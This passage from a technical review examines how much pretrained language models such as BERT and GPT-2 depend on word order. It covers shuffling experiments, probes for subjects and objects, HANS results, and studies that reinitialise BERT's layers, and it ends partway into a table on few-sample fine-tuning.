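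(The paper labels the QQP figures used here as F1 and a lower set as accuracy. The labels must be the wrong way round, because QQP has too few duplicates for F1 to be that much higher than accuracy.)

The shuffled and reordered sentences contain exactly the same words, so the 14-point difference on MNLI comes from their order alone. A classifier fine-tuned on normal text clearly needs its input in a plausible order. But IBIS never saw the true order. Its output depends only on the bag of words $B$ and on random choices that have nothing to do with the label $y$, so for any order $\hat\pi$ that it produces,

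$$P(y \mid B, \hat\pi) = P(y \mid B).$$

Reordering therefore adds no information about the label, so the 79.4% on MNLI is achievable from the words alone. The original order can account for at most the remaining 4.3 points of this classifier's accuracy.

Hessel and Schofield's BERT, fine-tuned and tested on shuffled text, scored within a point of IBIS on MNLI, QNLI and SST-2. On these tasks, a classifier that learns to manage without word order is about as accurate as one that gets a likely order from another model. On the small datasets (RTE, MRPC and STS-B), IBIS did better by four to six points, probably because a few thousand examples are too few for BERT to adapt to shuffled text.

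The high scores do not mean that BERT repairs shuffled sentences internally. If it did, repairing them beforehand would not help. IBIS also needs about 28,000 GPT-2 evaluations to repair an average newspaper sentence, whereas BERT reads its input once. IBIS relies on knowledge of likely word orders that GPT-2 learned from ordered text. So the redundancy of word order is no evidence that a model can do without syntax, since restoring the order requires knowledge of English word order.

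On CoLA, BERT fine-tuned on shuffled text scored only 14.3, against 39.2 with IBIS. GPT-2 can often find a grammatical order for the words of an acceptable sentence, but many unacceptable sentences have no grammatical order, and the classifier can detect the difference.

### How often the original meaning survives

A model can score near normal on a task without the original sentence. To find out how much of the meaning IBIS preserved, three people compared 250 Wikipedia sentences with their reordered versions. Only 47 of the reordered versions matched the original exactly. Among sentences of fewer than 20 words, more than half kept the same or a similar meaning, but this share dropped sharply as sentences got longer. Overlap with the original wording also fell, from 77 out of 100 for sentences of five to nine words to 31 for those of 40 to 49 words.

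These ratings fit badly with the paper's claim that one can "rarely" rearrange a sentence into something substantially different. One reordered sentence has Marx and Lenin furthering Mao's thesis instead of the reverse. The GLUE scores stay high partly because the words determine their order and partly because models can do the tasks despite mistakes about word order, and the IBIS experiment cannot separate these two causes.

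Word order is most redundant over short stretches. In a second experiment, GPT-2 predicted the next word of a text when the order of the last seven words was unknown. It weighted all 5,040 possible orders by their probability. The true order was the most probable 83% of the time, and GPT-2 predicted the next word correctly 36.3% of the time, against 38.1% with the order known. When it weighted all orders equally, accuracy fell to 14.3%. These results may slightly overstate how well order can be recovered, because the test text was a reconstruction of GPT-2's training data and the 43 tokens before the seven words stayed in order.

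### Moving words and breaking words

IBIS tests whether order can be recovered. *Local Structure Matters Most* (Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2021) examines which kind of disorder lowers model performance most. It distinguishes local structure (which characters are next to each other) from global structure (where characters appear in the text).

Their local measure, chrF-2, is roughly the share of neighbouring character pairs that survive a change. Their global measure, the index displacement count (IDC), is the average distance that a character moves, as a fraction of the text's length $k$:

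$$\mathrm{IDC} = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \left|p'(j) - p(j)\right|$$

Here $p(j)$ is the original position of character $j$ and $p'(j)$ its new one. Reversing a text gives the maximum, about 0.5. The paper applies three changes to "The scholar is typesetting.":

| Change | Result | chrF-2 | IDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the words | scholar typesetting is The. | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Shuffle groups of subwords | is typeThe schosetting lar. | 0.84 | 0.35 |
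| Swap neighbouring characters | heT cshlori sa typeesttnig. | 0.32 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the 27 characters move a total of 210 places, and dividing by 27² gives 0.29. Word shuffling moves text a long way but leaves almost every letter beside its old neighbours. Character swaps move letters only a short way but separate many of them from their old neighbours.

Clouâtre and colleagues fine-tuned models on normal GLUE text and tested them on 50 versions of the validation sets. One version was unchanged, and the others shuffled whole texts, shuffled phrases of varying length, or swapped neighbours, at the level of words, subwords (the tokenizer's pieces) or characters. For RoBERTa, BART and several older kinds of network, the GLUE score correlated strongly with chrF-2 and only weakly with IDC. For example, fully shuffling the subwords lowered RoBERTa's score about as much as swapping one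 character in ten with its neighbour. These two changes had similar chrF-2 values but very different IDC values.

Scores followed chrF-2 just as closely in networks that read single characters, so broken words probably don't hurt only because the tokenizer no longer recognises them. However, shuffling words or subwords had no effect on a RoBERTa-style network without pretraining, and fixing its position embeddings at zero changed its score by only about two points either way. It had not learned to use position from one task's examples, which matches what Ravishankar and colleagues found when they added position embeddings just before fine-tuning.

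The correlation with chrF-2 is less informative about word order than it seems, because more than half of the 50 versions scramble characters. These versions account for most of the range of chrF-2, while shuffling whole words hardly lowers it. The experiment mainly shows that destroying words does more damage than moving them. The redundancy explanation predicts this, because the order of a sentence can be inferred from its words only if they are recognisable.

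Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022), in *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, repeated the experiment with three multilingual encoders on eight tasks. They fine-tuned the models in English and scrambled only the test text in the other languages. The pattern held broadly across more than 120 languages, but most of those languages appear in only one task, which is to find a sentence's translation by comparing vectors. The other seven tasks cover 3 to 15 languages each.

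Two exceptions stood out. Text in Chinese characters was less sensitive to local scrambling, probably because a single character, such as the one for "water", can be a whole word, which scrambling leaves intact. The other exception was PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, where moving words lowered the score even when their neighbours mostly stayed the same.

### Moving phrases and clauses

Random shuffling breaks up phrases, and a sentence may be easier to recover if its phrases survive. Taktasheva, Mikhailov and Artemova (2021), in *Shaking Syntactic Trees on the Sesame Street*, made three kinds of controlled change to sentences in English, Swedish and Russian, with 10,000 sentences for each kind. They reordered the words of a single phrase ("He did not go school to yesterday"), moved whole clauses ("That she has been resurrected he manages to tell her"), or shuffled all the words.

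They then extracted a dependency tree from the attention weights of two multilingual models, M-BERT and the encoder of M-BART, without training a probe. An algorithm treats the weights as the strengths of links between words and picks the strongest tree, which is scored by the share of its links that match the correct parse. Reordering phrases or clauses hardly affected the score, but fully shuffling the words did. In one Swedish example, the trees for the original sentence and a version with a reordered phrase both scored 0.86.

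Taktasheva and colleagues describe the models as showing little to no sensitivity to the milder changes. A good parser should show the same on this measure, because moving a clause to the front leaves the correct dependency tree unchanged. The probability that the models assign to a sentence is a better test of whether they are sensitive to the change, and it dropped significantly for both moved clauses and shuffled words.

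Surprisingly, the trees were nearly as good when the researchers replaced the position embeddings with random numbers or, in most cases, with zeros. The attention weights apparently link words largely by what they are, such as a preposition with a noun, which is one way words can substitute for their order. In Russian, more attention heads were insensitive to the changes, which Taktasheva and colleagues connect to the language's free word order and more complex syntax.

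### Order in distant text

Models that predict the next word use hundreds of earlier tokens, and the exact order of distant ones might matter little. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, tested this by training GPT-2-style models from scratch on Wikipedia. Each model predicted a stretch of 512 tokens after reading another 512 tokens, which the researchers had altered. If $L$ is the prediction error on new text, the share of useful information that an alteration destroys is

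$$A = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the error with the distant text intact and $L_{\text{none}}$ the error without it. Because each model trained on the same kind of alteration that it met in the test, unfamiliar input cannot explain a loss.

| Change to the earlier 512 tokens | Next 256 tokens | The 256 after that |
|---|---|---|
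| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the text | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle words inside each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Use older text from the same article instead | 55% | 69% |

Small local shuffles destroy little of the information that helps predict the next 256 tokens, even though they can turn "man bites dog" into "dog bites man". Deleting everything except nouns and verbs removed only 13% of that information. Shuffling all the words destroyed much more, perhaps because it also mixes words from different sentences.

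The paper's abstract reports a loss of less than 15% from shuffling words within sentences at both distances, but the experiments found 55% for the later tokens. The percentages for the later tokens are shares of a small quantity, however, because lengthening the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4%.

When a model first saw the altered text at test time, many more changes hurt its predictions, including deletions that did no harm when the model was trained on them. Even then, shuffling words matters only for nearby predictions. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) shuffled the first half of a 512-token passage for an already trained model and found that its predictions hardly changed beyond 50 tokens from the shuffled part.

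### Scrambled letters and large generative models

The same redundancy exists inside words, where the letters usually determine their order. In *Unnatural Error Correction*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2023) scrambled the letters of every word in recent news sentences, which models were unlikely to have memorised, and asked models to restore the text. GPT-4 removed about 95% of the errors, counted in single-letter edits, even when any letter could move. Weaker models of the time did much worse unless the first and last letters stayed in place.

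GPT-4 could also use text in which the letters within each word were scrambled. When answering questions about a scrambled news passage, it kept 87.8% of the advantage that the readable passage gave it over a passage of random letters. On algebra word problems with every word of the question scrambled, its accuracy fell only from 66.9% to 64.2%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. The words stayed in order, so each one was also easier to guess from its neighbours.

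Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, looked for the cause in English itself. They sorted the letters of every word in the British National Corpus alphabetically and counted the words that became indistinguishable, as "listen" and "silent" do. Only 0.12% of the vocabulary was affected when the first and last letters stayed fixed, and 1.27% when all letters were sorted. The 1.27% figure understates the problem because the affected words include very common ones such as "with" and "how". Multiplying the number of affected words by their average frequency gives about 36 million occurrences, roughly a third of the corpus.

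Context resolves most of these cases. When Sperduti and Moreo masked each ambiguous word in its normal sentence, BERT gave the right candidate the higher score about 97% of the time. But they report no baseline that always picks the more common candidate. Such a baseline would also do well on pairs such as "with" and "whit". BERT sometimes failed on pairs of rarer words, choosing correctly between "spectre" and "sceptre" only 39% of the time.

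They also trained three small BERT models from scratch, on normal Wikipedia text and on the two sorted versions. The average GLUE scores were 0.712 for normal text, 0.675 with the middle letters sorted and 0.694 with all letters sorted. The small loss is not surprising, because sorting always turns a given word into the same string, much like the word replacement that Wu, Liu and Potts used, except that a few words end up with the same string. The models can learn such a consistent code, but this doesn't show that they can read randomly scrambled letters as GPT-4 did.

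The tests with shuffled reasoning chains showed that large models also tolerate scrambled word order when the task is to find content. How well they can restore the exact order is harder to judge, because the words of a scrambled sentence often have several valid orders. *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* therefore uses four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order.

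### Words that allow two meanings

The redundancy explanation fails when the same words can form two sensible sentences. "Ray helped Lu" and "Lu helped Ray" are equally plausible, so you can't tell from the words alone who helped whom. Such reversible sentences are common in descriptions of what people do to each other. In the experiment by Mahowald and colleagues, people found it harder to identify the doer when both nouns were living beings, and hardest when the subject was lifeless and the object was living, as in "shops have owners".

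A method that starts from the bag of words will also replace an unusual meaning with a more common one. IBIS turned "The mouse chases the cat" into "The cat chases the mouse", and changed a bet in which the winner owes the loser 50 dollars into an ordinary one. A stronger language model would not necessarily help, because the more common meaning is also the more probable one.

A procedure that uses only the words cannot distinguish two sentences that have the same words in different orders. This is why RoBERTa did little better than chance on PAWS when Sinha and colleagues shuffled all its training and test text.

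Because such sentences are a minority in ordinary text, an average score reveals little about how a model handles them.

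## Sentences whose meaning depends on order

"The chef chopped the onion" and "the onion chopped the chef" contain the same words, so a reader can tell who did the chopping only from their order. Sentences like these are too rare in ordinary text to affect average scores much, so several studies test them separately, using examples where the words stay the same and the answer depends only on their order. On these examples, pretrained BERT uses word order, but BERT fine-tuned on MNLI mostly ignores it.

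### Subjects and objects in BERT's layers

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, trained probes to tell from a noun's vector whether the noun is the subject or the object of its verb. They used one probe for each of BERT-base's twelve layers, one for the input vectors (layer 0), and one for the word embeddings alone, without position or context. Each probe was a neural network with 64 hidden units, trained on 864 subjects and 864 objects from parsed English sentences.

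The word-only probe can learn only which nouns tend to be subjects and which tend to be objects. Papadimitriou and colleagues used it to divide the nouns into typical and atypical ones. A noun is typical if the probe predicts its role correctly, like "chef" in "the chef chopped the onion". It is atypical if the probe predicts its role wrongly, as it probably would for "onion" in "the onion made the chef cry".

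For typical nouns, the probes were accurate from layer 0 to layer 12. For atypical nouns, the probes on the early layers mostly predicted the role the word suggests, which is the wrong one. Their predictions moved towards the correct role over the first half of the network and became accurate only after the middle layers. (The paper plots these results but doesn't give a number for each layer.) Because most nouns are typical, average accuracy over all nouns is high in every layer and hides this change.

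Part of the rise in accuracy follows from the definition of atypical nouns. The word-only probe gets all of them wrong, so its accuracy is 0%, and accuracy would rise to 50% in a layer that had merely lost information about the words. Only the accuracy above 50% in the upper layers is evidence that BERT uses the sentence to determine the role.

The second test controls for the other words in the sentence, which might also reveal a noun's role. Papadimitriou and colleagues automatically swapped the subject and object in natural sentences, so that "A girl raises her hand" became "A hand raises her girl". The same probes, without further training, were highly accurate on both versions in the higher layers. Since both versions contain the same words, co-occurrence cannot explain this accuracy, and the vector for "hand" must depend on the word's position.

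A probe might still succeed using only whether a noun comes early or late in the sentence, since English subjects usually come first. To rule this out, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested new probes on sentences in which no word had moved more than two places. Accuracy on atypical nouns fell to about chance, while accuracy on typical nouns stayed high. They conclude that approximate position is not enough and that the vectors reflect exact word order.

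This control is weaker than it looks. The two nouns in "the chef chopped the onion" are only three places apart, so moving each noun two places can reverse their order, and then even a perfect reader could not recover their roles.

The results for GPT-2 were similar, which also suggests that they partly depend on a simple cue. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so in "the onion chopped the chef" its vector for "onion" depends only on "the" and "onion". A probe that classifies this noun as a subject cannot be using the verb. It probably relies on the absence of an earlier verb, which is a good rule for English but much simpler than parsing the sentence. BERT can use the whole sentence, though the experiment doesn't show how much of it BERT needs.

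### What pretrained BERT predicts

Word prediction shows how the model uses the information that probes find in its vectors. *What BERT Is Not* (Ettinger, 2020) tests pretrained BERT on sentences from psychology experiments. One set has 34 two-sentence passages whose last word depends on the first sentence. In one, a man can't get the red colour off his face after a kiss, and he asks the woman to stop wearing "lipstick". Ettinger masked the last word and shuffled the words of the first sentence 100 times. She also tried cutting the second sentence down to the two words before the masked word.

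| Model and measure | Normal | First sentence shuffled | Second sentence cut | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, expected word ranked first | 23.5% | 14.1% ± 3.1 | 14.7% | 8.1% ± 3.4 |
| BERT-large, expected word ranked first | 35.3% | 17.4% ± 3.5 | 17.6% | 10.0% ± 3.0 |
| BERT-base, expected word in top five | 52.9% | 36.1% ± 2.8 | 35.3% | 22.1% ± 3.2 |
| BERT-large, expected word in top five | 52.9% | 39.2% ± 3.9 | 32.4% | 21.3% ± 3.7 |

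Shuffling lowered all four scores, but BERT kept between half and three quarters of its correct predictions. Many of the items it still got right contain a word that nearly gives away the answer, such as "touchdown" for football or "checkmate" for chess. BERT-large's lead over BERT-base in ranking the correct word first shrank from twelve points to three, another sign that more of the advantage of better encoders comes from word order.

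The test has so few passages that BERT-base's fall from 23.5% to 14.1% means it got about five right instead of eight. The ± figures cover only the variation between shuffles, not the uncertainty from the small sample.

Shuffled text is also unfamiliar to the model, which may account for some of the loss. Ettinger's role reversals avoid this problem because both orders are grammatical. In one pair, BERT must complete "the restaurant owner forgot which customer the waitress had ___" and the same sentence with "customer" and "waitress" exchanged. "Served" fits only the first. BERT-base gave the verb a higher probability in the appropriate order for 75.0% of the items, and BERT-large for 86.4%.

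The preference was often tiny. When Ettinger required a difference of more than 0.01 in probability, the figures fell to 31.8% and 43.2%. When people complete these sentences, the share who choose the verb differs by an average of 0.233 between the two orders. She concludes that BERT is less sensitive to the reversal than people are. She is probably right, although a fixed threshold can miss a preference in sentences with many possible endings, where BERT gives every verb a low probability.

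In the restaurant example the difference was large, at 0.6 for BERT-large, yet "served" was still the model's top prediction when the customer was the subject. The model apparently detected the reversal but lacked a better verb for what a customer does to a waitress. Ettinger attributes such errors to weak knowledge of events, or of what the roles imply, rather than to an inability to distinguish the orders.

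She also replaced one noun at a time with "one" or "other". BERT-large's top-five accuracy on these sentences fell from 37.5% to about 20%, whereas BERT-base's fell from 27.3% to 26.1% or 22.7%, depending on the noun replaced. BERT-base seems to predict the verb mostly from one of the two nouns, which would make their order less useful to it.

### The word-overlap heuristic

Fine-tuned classifiers do much worse on sentences of this kind. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI predict "entailment" whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test this. It has 30,000 sentence pairs made from 30 templates and covers three versions of the shortcut, which gives the right answer for half of the pairs. The table shows BERT-base's accuracy on HANS after fine-tuning on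 MNLI, where it scored 84%.

| Shortcut: assume the premise entails ... | Pair on which it fails | Pairs where it is right | Pairs where it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any hypothesis made of its words | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors | 95% | 16% |
| any continuous stretch of it | The doctor near the actor danced → The actor danced | 99% | 4% |
| any complete grammatical unit of it | If the artist slept, the actor ran → The artist slept | 98% | 16% |

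When the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in the first row, BERT's accuracy was 0%, the same as a bag-of-words model trained on the same data. Guessing would score 50%. BERT did use order in some other cases, scoring 39%, for instance, on pairs like "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor".

The pairs are not especially hard for people. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "entailment" (75%) or not (77%), so they were not using the shortcut. Their figures come from the 95 workers who passed easy control questions, which more than half of those recruited failed.

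McCoy and colleagues mostly blame MNLI. Among its 392,702 training pairs, 2,158 support the overlap shortcut and only 261 contradict it. A classifier that always follows the shortcut is right on 89% of the pairs where it applies, and wrong on less than 0.1% of the training set. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care" and "I care"), so the classifier could handle those with a separate rule about negation. McCoy and colleagues also cite Goldberg's finding that BERT gets subject–verb agreement right, which requires distinguishing subjects from objects. They think fine-tuning on a corpus much smaller than the pretraining corpus is unlikely to have erased this ability.

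A follow-up supports their view. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. All 100 classifiers scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI. On the pairs with subject and object exchanged, they scored from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%, so the original 0% was at the bottom of the range. The same pretrained weights led to some classifiers that completely ignored the exchange and others that detected it in most pairs, even though their MNLI accuracy was nearly the same.

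Even MNLI contains a few such pairs. In one premise, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows Gray Cloud, and the hypothesis swaps the two horses. All 100 classifiers got this pair wrong.

### What a few hundred examples change

*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min et al., 2020) gives two possible explanations for these failures. BERT's pretrained vectors may lack the necessary syntactic information, in which case the model would have to learn each construction from scratch. Alternatively, the vectors may contain this information, but training on MNLI may not teach the classifier to use it. A few examples of one construction should then help with others too.

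To find out, they took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject and object, and labelled each original and its swapped version as a pair without entailment. For example, "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" does not entail "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training set and fine-tuned BERT-base as usual. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The table shows accuracy on HANS.

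| Pair | Entailed? | None added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | no | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | no | 41% | 81% | 89% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | no | 33% | 77% | 83% |
| The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | no | 1% | 29% | 13% |
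| The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | no | 12% | 21% | 23% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists → The tourists supported the authors | yes | 100% | 67% | 67% |

Adding about 400 examples, 0.1% of the training set, was enough for BERT to score perfectly on sentences with exchanged subjects and objects. Accuracy also rose steeply on sentences with prepositional phrases and relative clauses, which the added examples did not target. Adding randomly shuffled pairs with random labels gave no such gain. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already had abstract syntactic representations and that the new examples taught it to use them.

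A simpler rule, rejecting any hypothesis in which a noun has switched sides of the verb, would explain much of the same pattern. It would get the first three rows right but fail on the passives, where nouns can switch sides without changing the meaning or stay in place while the meaning changes. It would gain little on hypotheses copied from a continuous stretch of the premise, because nothing in them moves. The rule doesn't explain everything, because the classifier still accepted two thirds of the entailed passives, and accuracy on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary" rose from 2% to 50%. Still, the gains are stronger evidence that BERT learned to use word order than that it learned to parse.

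Min and colleagues treat the passives as a possible case of missing knowledge. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found the same weakness when they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI. BERT then scored 100% on HANS. It still scored 100% on pairs with subject and object exchanged when those were left out of the added pairs, but it scored 0% on the misleading passives when those were left out. Their bag-of-words model reached only 26% on the overlap pairs that break the shortcut, even after training on all 30 templates.

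Together, these results suggest that pretrained BERT encodes order and uses it to predict words when order matters, while fine-tuning on MNLI produces a classifier that has little need for it. The nouns' vectors can contain information about who did what, but unless the training labels depend on that information, it may never reach the opening marker's vector, which is the only input to the classification layer. Rau and Kamps found a similar effect in search ranking, where fine-tuning on normal text made the marker's vector slightly less sensitive to order.

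One link in this argument is still indirect, because Papadimitriou and colleagues probed pretrained BERT, whereas the HANS experiments measured the answers of fine-tuned classifiers. Running the same probes on a classifier that fails HANS would show whether its noun vectors still distinguish subjects from objects.

### Larger encoders and longer fine-tuning

The failure on HANS is partly specific to small encoders and short training. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, 2022) fine-tuned several encoders on MNLI and tested them on the word-overlap part of HANS after one epoch and after six. The scores are medians of six runs, and the last column averages the two before it.

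| Encoder | Passes | MNLI | Shortcut right | Shortcut wrong | Average on HANS overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1 | 83.8 | 97.3 | 3.6 | 50.5 |
| BERT-base | 6 | 84.5 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| BERT-large | 1 | 84.9 | 91.1 | 27.6 | 59.4 |
| BERT-large | 6 | 85.8 | 82.6 | 68.0 | 75.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9 | 99.4 | 9.7 | 54.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1 | 98.0 | 76.8 | 87.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8 | 99.8 | 81.4 | 90.6 |
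| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 96.0 |

RoBERTa-large nearly solves this part of HANS without any added examples, so the 261 exceptions in MNLI are enough for a good encoder. Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the shortcut by the gap between the two HANS columns, which shrinks from 93.7 points to 18.5 for BERT-base. This measure overstates BERT-base's progress. After six passes it no longer follows the shortcut consistently, but it hasn't learned the correct rule either, since its average of 52.8% is hardly above guessing.

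The training examples are not the whole explanation. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base have nearly the same architecture and saw the same MNLI pairs, yet after six passes RoBERTa-base got 76.8% of the misleading pairs right and BERT-base got 43.5%. The difference must come largely from pretraining.

Bandel and colleagues suggest that better pretrained models learn more from rare examples. As evidence, they report that the large models beat the base models by 15% to 33% in perplexity on improbable sentences, but by only 4% to 8% on probable ones. This fits their explanation but doesn't test it. A larger model might also represent order better, as Ettinger's results on role reversals suggest.

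The improvement doesn't carry over to every task. After fine-tuning on Quora questions, none of their encoders correctly rejected more than 42% of the PAWS pairs that use the same words but differ in meaning.

BERT-base's pretrained weights have not changed since 2018, and *UNMASK* (2026) reports that after plain fine-tuning on MNLI it still scores only 9.5% on the misleading overlap pairs. A method that searches the training data for shortcuts and discourages the model from relying on them raised this to 54.3% and lowered its MNLI score by about one point. The three runs behind the 54.3% figure varied by ±18.9 points, so whether a given BERT-base classifier uses word order still depends heavily on chance.

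## Replacing pretrained layers with random weights before fine-tuning

Reinitialisation replaces the pretrained weights of some layers with random ones before fine-tuning. The text stays in order, whereas shuffling removes information from the text and keeps the pretrained weights.

In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), Tamkin, Singh and colleagues applied this method to BERT-base because they doubted that probes explain why fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning changes the weights that a probe leaves frozen, so a layer could be a good starting point for learning a task even if a probe detects nothing useful in its vectors.

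### How the BERT experiments work

Tamkin and colleagues used three GLUE tasks: SST-2 (film reviews), QNLI (questions and answers) and CoLA (grammar). They fine-tuned on random samples of 500, 5,000 and 50,000 examples, though CoLA has too few examples for the largest sample. Because small samples vary a lot, they drew a new sample for each run and repeated every 500-example setting 50 times.

All the models kept BERT's pretrained embeddings, so even the comparison model, with all twelve layers reinitialised, started with useful word vectors.

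Residual connections limit the damage that a random layer does at the start of training. Each of a layer's two steps computes

$$y = \mathrm{LN}(x + F(x))$$

where $F$ is either attention or the feed-forward network, and LN (layer normalisation) rescales each token's vector to a standard size. If $F(x)$ is small, the vector passes through almost unchanged. BERT's random starting weights are small, with a variance of about 0.0003. Multiplying a vector of 768 numbers by a matrix of such weights shrinks its mean square to roughly 768 × 0.0003, or 0.24 of what it was. Attention applies two of these matrices in a row, so its output has at most about 6% of the mean square of the vector it joins. A random layer therefore starts out close to a copying machine, and fine-tuning can leave it that way or put it to use.

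Tamkin and colleagues point out that the residual connection cannot fully bypass a reinitialised layer, because reinitialisation also resets the scaling parameters that layer normalisation has learned. When they kept those parameters in a separate test, the scores did not improve.

### Which layers matter for which task

The first experiment reinitialised every layer above layer $k$, for each $k$ from 0 to 12. With $k = 3$, layers 1 to 3 keep their pretrained weights and layers 4 to 12 start from random ones. The paper plots the scores but does not list the numbers. When examples are plentiful, the first three layers provide most of full BERT's advantage over the comparison model. With 500 examples, the middle and later layers are needed too. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that the network can learn a substitute for the missing pretrained layers from a large dataset, but depends on them when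 the dataset is small.

They also checked whether the reinitialised models needed more training. With 5,000 examples, training for up to ten epochs instead of three made little difference. With 500 examples, five epochs improved scores by several points, so they used five for that setting. Raising the learning rate fivefold for the random layers made the results more variable but no better.

This experiment changes both the number of pretrained layers and their location. To separate the two effects, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 5,000 examples for each block of three neighbouring layers. One had random weights in that block, and the other had random weights in all the other layers. The early blocks were generally the most useful, but performance on SST-2 fell most without the pretrained middle layers, whereas for QNLI the early layers were the hardest to replace.

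The QNLI result fits what Pham and colleagues found in RoBERTa, where most of the heads that matched words between question and answer were in the first three layers. If BERT also matches words early, its first layers would help with QNLI for a reason that has little to do with word order. Nobody has checked this on the reinitialised models.

Reinitialising any single layer had little effect, except that CoLA scores fell when it was the first layer. Tamkin and colleagues offer two explanations. Neighbouring layers may hold redundant information, or they may constrain what the random layer learns, because it has to accept the output of one and supply the input of the other.

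### Putting the pretrained layers in the wrong order

Tamkin and colleagues tested whether pretraining helps simply by giving each layer well-scaled weights that are easy to train, regardless of the layer's position. They shuffled the order of all twelve pretrained layers before fine-tuning, and scores fell to slightly above those of the comparison model with random layers.

This is the clearest result in the paper. The shuffled network contains the same pretrained weights as BERT, so the benefit of pretraining must depend on how the layers work together. That partly supports the pipeline idea, since each layer evidently needs as input the kind of vector that the layers before it produce. But it does not show that the pipeline's steps correspond to parsing, semantic roles and coreference.

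The experiment used the same ten random orders for each task. Orders that worked badly for one task also tended to work badly for the others, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.83. With only ten orders, these correlations are imprecise. When calculated from scores instead of ranks, the correlation between SST-2 and QNLI was 0.46 and not statistically significant.

Randomly reordering the twelve layers leaves only one in its place on average, and the original first layer stays first only one time in twelve. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the harm comes from disturbing the whole sequence or mainly from misplacing the first layers.

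### When BERT "suffers only marginally"

Wu, Liu and Potts summarise these experiments by saying that BERT's performance on GLUE tasks "suffers only marginally" when some layers are reinitialised. With 5,000 examples, this is accurate for reinitialising any single layer, except the first layer on CoLA. It is also a fair description of reinitialising later layers when there are many examples.

The summary is wrong as a general statement. With 500 examples, reinitialising the middle and later layers hurts performance considerably, and with 5,000, reinitialising three layers can matter if they are the early ones (for QNLI) or the middle ones (for SST-2). The summary also leaves out the shuffled layers, where every pretrained weight is still present but most of the benefit disappears. Wu, Liu and Potts's own tests with replaced words also count against it, since the lead of pretrained models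 over random ones grew as the models got deeper.

The three tasks are also a narrow basis for claims about GLUE. Tamkin and colleagues did not test RTE or MRPC, its inference and paraphrase tasks with small training sets, where losing pretrained layers should do the most harm.

### Why probes point to different layers

Tamkin and colleagues compared the reinitialisation results with those of probes for the same three tasks. Each probe was a linear classifier trained on the full dataset, using a frozen layer's vectors averaged over the sentence. For SST-2, the probes did best on the later layers and were near chance on the first three. Yet keeping those three layers and reinitialising the rest gave large gains after fine-tuning. For CoLA, the probes found no useful information in any layer, although fine-tuning from the same layers produced a good classifier.

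The two measures can disagree because an early layer may combine each word with its neighbours in a way that makes sentiment easier to work out, but not yet detectable by a linear classifier. Fine-tuning can add the remaining steps, while a probe has only one step to work with. With 500 fine-tuning examples, the reinitialisation curves looked more like the probing curves, especially for SST-2 and QNLI. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on few examples is closer to probing because the weights change less before the model starts to overfit.

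The near-chance scores are suspicious, though, because a linear classifier on averaged vectors from BERT's first layers ought to do much better than guessing. Those layers still carry each word's identity, and Hessel and Schofield's bag-of-words baseline reached 80% on SST-2. The paper lists a single learning rate of 0.00002, which is normal for fine-tuning a whole network but very low for training a small classifier from scratch. If the probes used it too, early stopping may have ended their training before they had learned much. The contrast between probing and fine-tuning is probably real but smaller than the curves suggest.

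### Random top layers that improve fine-tuning

Replacing some pretrained layers with random weights can even help. *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studied why fine-tuning the 24-layer BERT-large on small datasets often goes wrong. One cause was the usual optimiser, which omits a standard correction to its early steps. Without the correction, 48% of fine-tuning runs on RTE scored below 55%, close to guessing.

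With the optimiser fixed, they reinitialised the top one to six layers, choosing the number by validation score. They also reinitialised the pooler, a small layer that processes the opening marker's vector before classification. The table shows mean test scores over 20 runs, first after the usual three epochs and then after longer training, with the number of steps tuned for each dataset. All rows use 1,000 training examples except the last, which uses all 2,500 of RTE's.

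| Task | Standard, 3 epochs | Top reinitialised, 3 epochs | Standard, longer | Top reinitialised, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
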